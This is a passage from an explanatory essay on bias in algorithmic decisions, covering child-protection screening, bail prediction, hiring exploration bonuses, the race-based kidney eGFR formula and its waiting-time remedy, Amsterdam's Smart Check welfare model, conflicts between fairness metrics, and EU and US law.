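The trial compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. The law barred the county from letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate what would have happened if it had. They conclude that the algorithm alone would probably have protected children less well than the workers did with its help, and would have put Hispanic and low-income families under more surveillance. Workers with the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following it. Their notes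 suggest that they spent more of the discussion on recent changes in the family.

### When did software narrow the gap?

In both examples where automation narrowed the gap, people had been treating similar cases differently. Mortgage lenders had rejected minority applicants whom an even-handed lender would have accepted, and social workers had investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. Applying the same measure to every case left these decision-makers, or the systems that replaced them, less room for such unequal treatment.

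A test can help an employer in the same way. Braun and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Autor and Scarborough of a national retail chain that introduced a standardised job test. The people it then hired stayed longer, and the minority share of hires did not fall. This is a closer comparison than the pymetrics study offers, because it compares the same company's hiring with and without the test. However, the study found only that the test did not widen inequality in hiring, not that it narrowed it.

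Software does less to reduce a gap that is already in its inputs. The child-protection algorithm relied on families' past contact with the authorities, so on its own it would have directed more attention to families who had already received a lot. The workers could compensate because they also knew about the current allegation.

People do not always use that freedom to make decisions fairer. Grimon and Mills cite a 2019 study by Albright in which decision-makers overrode an algorithm's recommendations in ways that reinforced existing biases. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) on a large company, where hiring decisions were more discriminatory when made with algorithmic recommendations than when people made them alone. Combining human judgment with an algorithm can therefore widen or narrow gaps. The combination may have worked in Colorado because the teams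 had information the model lacked and discussed each case together.

### The missing half of the comparison

Grimon and Mills could follow every child, but courts see new crimes only by the people they release, a problem known as selective labels. This limits any comparison between judges and algorithms. Grimon and Mills cite Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions, among other research, as a sign that algorithms may be less biased than people.

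Raw gaps in jailing between groups are easy to compare, because this only requires counting whom the judge jailed and whom the algorithm would have jailed. It is harder to tell whether the judge or the algorithm treats equally risky people alike.

Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can answer part of this question. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 27 are arrested again, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 19 are. An algorithm can pick the 20 it rates most dangerous from the 90 the lenient judge released. If 13 of those 20 were among the people arrested again, also jailing the 20 would have left 70 people free, of whom 14 were arrested again, compared with the strict judge's 19. The researchers can then count how many Black defendants each method would have jailed.

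This method can test what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge, but not what happens when it releases someone whom every judge would have jailed. The first ten defendants in the example also stay in jail because the lenient judge jailed them, so the algorithm's total includes any prejudice in that decision. Uneven policing also distorts the data on new arrests.

Employers have the same gap in their knowledge, but they can fill it more easily, because an extra interview is cheaper and safer than releasing a dangerous defendant. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes an algorithm that does this deliberately. It adds an "exploration bonus" to each applicant's predicted quality:

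score = prediction + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

In a simplified example, a company has interviewed 400 people with a common background, of whom 30% were good hires, and only 25 people with a rare background, of whom 28% were. An ordinary model ranks the common background higher. The exploring algorithm adds 4 points to the common background and 18 to the rare one, because an estimate from 25 interviews is much less certain, so it invites more people with the rare background.

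If those people's true success rate is 28%, the bonus shrinks as results come in, and after 400 interviews they fall behind again. If it is 35%, the company has found good employees whom its old records would have led it to reject. The bonus depends on how unfamiliar an applicant is, so a rich applicant with an unusual degree would get the same help, and a disadvantaged group benefits only if the company has seldom interviewed people like them.

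## What reduces the bias that reaches decisions?

Unequal resources affect a decision through people's abilities, the records of those abilities, the model trained on the records, and the people who act on its scores. A remedy can act at any of these points. As already mentioned, hospitals can predict illness instead of cost, police forces can discard some records of crimes their own patrols discovered, and employers can interview more people with unfamiliar backgrounds. Each remedy repairs a particular fault. For example, a better measure of illness helps a hospital find its sickest patients but doesn't change the reasons one group is sicker.

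### Better predictions or more help?

The most direct remedy is to give people the schooling, care or money they lack. When there isn't enough help for everyone, institutions often use a model to choose who gets it.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems in education. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme of data-driven advice for students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts which pupils are likely to leave school early, seems to have had little or no effect, according to an observational study by Perdomo and colleagues (2023). An observational study is weaker evidence than a trial, but the difference in results is plausible because Georgia State's students received advice, whereas a risk score helps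 a pupil only if somebody acts on it.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned the need for individual scores, arguing that Wisconsin could direct help about as well using only information about pupils' schools and districts.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Ten schools have 100 pupils each. In two of them, 40% of pupils will drop out, and in the other eight, 5% will. The authorities can afford to help 100 pupils. If they choose pupils by lottery from the two worst schools, they reach 40 future dropouts. If they use individual scores instead, and half of the pupils they choose would have dropped out, they reach 50. But if the scoring system costs as much as 20 places, they can help only 80 pupils and reach 40 future dropouts, the same number as with the lottery.

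Spending on prediction leaves less money for help. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, cites research by Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by admitting more people than by choosing recipients more accurately.

Choosing by school also has a drawback. In the example, 40 of the 120 future dropouts attend the eight better schools, and the lottery misses all 40. Scores are more useful when risk varies widely within schools, or when help is so expensive that each misplaced offer wastes a lot of money.

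If risk depends mostly on the school, it also makes sense to ask why so many pupils drop out of the two schools. Better teaching there would reach all 200 of their pupils, including those no model would have flagged. The Wisconsin study supports spending less on individual prediction, but it compared ways of choosing pupils, so it can't show how many more would have graduated if the state had spent the money on the schools.

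### A formula that made Black patients look healthier

Removing race from a model often changes little, because other features carry the same information. But removing it from a formula for kidney disease made a large difference, because the formula used race directly to calculate different results for Black patients.

Doctors can't easily measure how fast a person's kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product, along with details such as age and sex. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the first widely used formula, published in 1999, also used race. It raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, on the theory that they had more muscle on average. Later versions raised it by 16% or 8%.

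A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. If the formula without race gave a result of 17, a white patient would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test would get an estimate of 20.6 and would not. The Black patient would qualify only when the result without race fell to about 16.5. Waiting time is one of the main factors in who gets a kidney, so the delay also lowered Black patients' priority later on.

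Some experts thought that removing race from the formula would sacrifice accuracy to politics. Others answered that a yes-or-no entry for race that ignored ancestry and social conditions had never been good science. In 2021, a joint task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended a formula without race.

The national transplant network, OPTN, made that formula compulsory for transplant listing on 27 July 2022. This corrected future estimates, but people already on the list still had waiting times based on the old ones. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, hospitals had to start identifying Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, and restoring the waiting time they had lost, from 5 January 2023.

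HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate then declined slowly, at the same pace as among everyone else.

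The study estimated that transplants for other candidates rose by 0.6 per 1,000 listings, which could easily be chance. Kidneys are scarce, and if the number of transplants had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. Because the researchers compared trends before and after the policy, something else that happened at the same time could have contributed to the gain, but it would have had to affect mainly Black candidates.

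The waiting-time credit depended on old medical records, and those were often missing. Obayemi and colleagues examined a transplant centre in Chicago where 274 Black candidates were potentially eligible:

| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Had no qualifying laboratory result on file | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
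| Had died | 9 |

Those who received extra time gained between one month and 21 years. Many of the 104 may have had a suitable blood test at another clinic, or might have had one if they had seen a doctor earlier. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit in the first year and that the share varied between centres. Jesse Schold, who led that research, suspects that patients with better access to care had more old test results to show, which would mean the remedy worked least well for people with the least medical care.

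### What equal approvals cost one lender

Developers can also leave the records alone and change how a model learns from them. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested this on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year.

A simple statistical model without sensitive features had an AUC, or ranking accuracy, of 0.734. It approved applicants from a poorer ethnic minority group at 0.67 times the rate of others. Among applicants who would repay, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network, a more flexible model, raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the group's relative approval rate to 0.58.

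One remedy Alcarva tested was reweighing, which makes some past loans count more than others in training. Suppose 80 of 100 past borrowers in group A repaid and 60 of 100 in group B did. The overall repayment rate is 70%. If each repaid loan in group B counts as 70/60 of a loan and each default as 30/40, the group's weighted repayment rate is 70%. Weights calculated the same way lower group A's rate to 70%, so a model trained on the weighted loans is less likely to treat signs of group membership as signs of risk.

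Reweighing raised the approval ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points, meaning the model put about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a reliable borrower in the wrong order. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict applicants' groups from the first model's outputs, and penalises the first model when the second is right. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the simple model's AUC.

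Both ratios pass the four-fifths test that American regulators devised for hiring. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume, which appears to be true at this lender. But a small average loss of accuracy doesn't show what happened to the additional borrowers. Reweighing brings the model closer to the truth if group B's lower repayment rate was a measurement error. If the rate was accurate, the model now treats some risky borrowers as safe, and the extra loans may harm them.

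### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about Rotterdam's fraud model and other Dutch scandals, and tried to do better. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors in their applications, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

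Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took with a model for scoring welfare applicants. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 features, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council's objections led the city to drop some features, but the council still wanted the project stopped. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was out of proportion to the problem.

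Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned it.

The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city then tested its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens.

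Amsterdam then reweighted the training files. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, and more to Western ones. For applicants with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. In a new test on the same applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and others, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

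From June to August 2023 the model screened all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. The city ended the project that November.

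Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the extra investigations. Cases worth investigating were so common in the training files that the model's cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal is harder to explain. The city had adjusted the weights until the gap closed among one year's applicants, but the same weights would not necessarily suit the next year's. The model also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

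### Why a model can be fair and unfair at once

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which give different answers depending on the question:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
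| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but by the measure in the last row, the model was less reliable when it flagged a Dutch person. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

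Such conflicts arise whenever a prediction is imperfect and the outcome is more common in one group. The table implies that, according to the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. To see why this matters, suppose 50 of 100 applications in group A contain an error, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the applications with errors and 20% of those without.

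| | Errors caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Group B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less likely to be right in group B, because that group has more correct applications for the model to flag by mistake. Making the flags equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. For 80% of group B's flags to be right while the model still catches 16 errors, it could wrongly flag only 4 people, or 5% of group B's correct applications, compared with 20% of group A's.

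The general relationship is

f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t

where p is the share of a group's applications that contain an error, t is the share of those errors that the model catches, v is the share of flags that are right, and f is the share of correct applications that the model wrongly flags. If t and v are the same in two groups but p is not, f has to differ, unless every flag is right or the model catches nothing.

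Statistical parity, which requires equal rates of flagging across groups, adds another conflict. The model in the table flags 50 people in group A and 32 in group B, and even a perfect model would flag 50 and 20.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will commit new crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. But the program's scores were about equally reliable for both groups.

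Even when the measures can't all be equal, a model with better information can narrow several gaps together. If the model in the example caught every error and flagged nothing else, both error rates and the reliability of its flags would be the same in the two groups. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing a gap on one measure always widens a gap on another. Reweighting adds no information, though, so the city had less room to avoid a trade-off.

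### Should groups receive equal decisions?

If the measures conflict, somebody has to choose between them, and much of the argument has been about statistical parity, which requires selecting people from every group at the same rate. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued that the choice depends on a belief about the data that the data can't confirm. One such belief, which they called "what you see is what you get", is that the records show people's real abilities about equally well in every group. Under this belief, an employer who hires from all groups at equal rates will treat some equally able people differently. The competing belief, "we're all equal", is that groups don't really differ, so any gap in the records must come from how people were measured, and equal hiring rates correct that error.

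Hertweck and colleagues point out that "equal" could mean equal in ability now or equal in potential at birth. Nadia, the applicant who stacked shelves while Ruth took internships, had Ruth's potential but not her selling ability. Both beliefs about equality would support hiring from the two groups at the same rate if the test had misjudged Nadia, but only the belief in equal potential could support it if she had less training.

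This suggests a simple moral rule, that decisions should be equal across groups if, and only if, the groups start with equal potential and their later differences come from faulty measurement or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues find the rule attractive but reject it, giving a counterexample to each half.

In their first case, a severe disease is equally likely in every group at conception, but pollution during pregnancy makes it more common. Mothers in the green group more often live near chemical factories because discrimination has kept them poor. A treatment before birth cures the disease but causes regular migraines. A perfect test identifies which children need it, so green children receive it more often than orange ones. The groups began with equal potential and injustice caused the difference between them, but equal treatment rates would still be absurd, because they would leave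 some sick children untreated or give some healthy children migraines for no benefit.

The other case is a flood. Rescue drones save more people in the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. A model that maximises the number of lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city, which makes an orange person perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person. The data contain no measurement errors, and the groups may live apart for innocent reasons. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for more equal chances, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved.

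Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that the disease case is the more convincing. It works because the accurate decision is best for every individual. Hiring is different, since a rejected applicant usually wanted the job. They reply that a favourable decision can also do harm, for example by admitting someone to a university course that is too hard for them. The flood case may show less than they intend. A green family and an orange family in the same suburb have the same complaint, so the case seems to support fairer chances for individuals in the suburbs, regardless of group.

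Hellman's idea that decision-makers have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice explains part of this. Treating more green children relieves the harm that pollution did, so it doesn't compound that harm. Rejecting Nadia because she lacks training that her parents couldn't afford does compound an earlier disadvantage. If that disadvantage was unjust, the company has a reason to hire her, though the cost of hiring a weaker salesperson might outweigh it. But Hellman's principle doesn't require equal hiring rates, and it doesn't apply to the flood, where no injustice came first.

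The cause of a gap therefore matters, but so does how the decision will affect the people subject to it. A company that could train new staff cheaply has a much stronger case for hiring Nadia than one that would have to dismiss her after six months.

### Change the model or the institution?

Some scholars think this debate focuses on the wrong problem. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) calls most work on biased models conservative because it preserves the existing social order. For instance, developers who try to make policing software more accurate accept that more efficient policing is the way to make people safer. Zajko, a sociologist, doesn't consider conservatism bad in itself and thinks parts of the existing order are worth keeping, but objects to making it the default because developers then treat the causes of inequality as somebody else's problem.

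Narayanan makes a more practical argument about hiring software that scores applicants' videos or games. Vendors advertise that their products pass bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested one product found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could treat all groups equally and still be useless. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so poorer applicants bear most of the burden, and an audit of a single tool can't detect this.

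Narayanan thinks such hiring software often covers up employers' ignorance of how to choose staff, so correcting its bias is "a bandage for a bandage".

Bail decisions are a similar case. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Most considered even a short time in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify holding them before trial. If they are right, making error rates equal across groups would only spread unjustified detention more evenly.

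One reply is that repairs to models have sometimes worked. Narayanan cites Amazon, which abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force, which changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Critics often say that small repairs like these delay deeper reform. Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test, but notes that movements to reform whole institutions, such as criminal justice, also have a mixed record. Broad redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and patients who need a kidney this year can't wait for equal access to health care.

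The kidney policy suggests that repairing models and changing institutions work best together. Replacing the formula alone would have left thousands of people with the waiting times that the old formula had given them. They got their lost time back because the transplant network also ordered hospitals to search their files. The Chicago centre's missing laboratory results then showed that another institutional change was needed, such as providing staff to help patients find old tests.

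What a repaired model achieves also depends on the institutions that use it. Narayanan describes how white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail. The scores were apparently no more biased than the judges had been. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, so even a perfectly fair score would have had the same problem.

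### What the law requires

The law determines which disparities an institution has to justify. France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), notes that deciding whether a disparity is discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. It also sees a tension between European rules. Banking and insurance rules often protect customers by stopping companies from selling them unsuitable products, while the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, focuses more on people whom a system wrongly excludes. A bank that refuses a doubtful loan may therefore satisfy the banking rules but raise questions under the AI Act.

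The AI Act classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

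These duties cover statistical bias fairly directly. Societal bias in accurate records is a harder case, because the duty to correct it depends on whether the resulting decisions would break discrimination law. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

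The US federal government has moved away from challenging neutral rules that have unequal effects. In April 2025 an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, the doctrine under which Duke Power lost its case. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

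However, an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue an employer whose test excludes one group more often and is unrelated to the job. But they must now usually find the evidence and pay for the case without federal help, and an applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell how the software scored everyone else.
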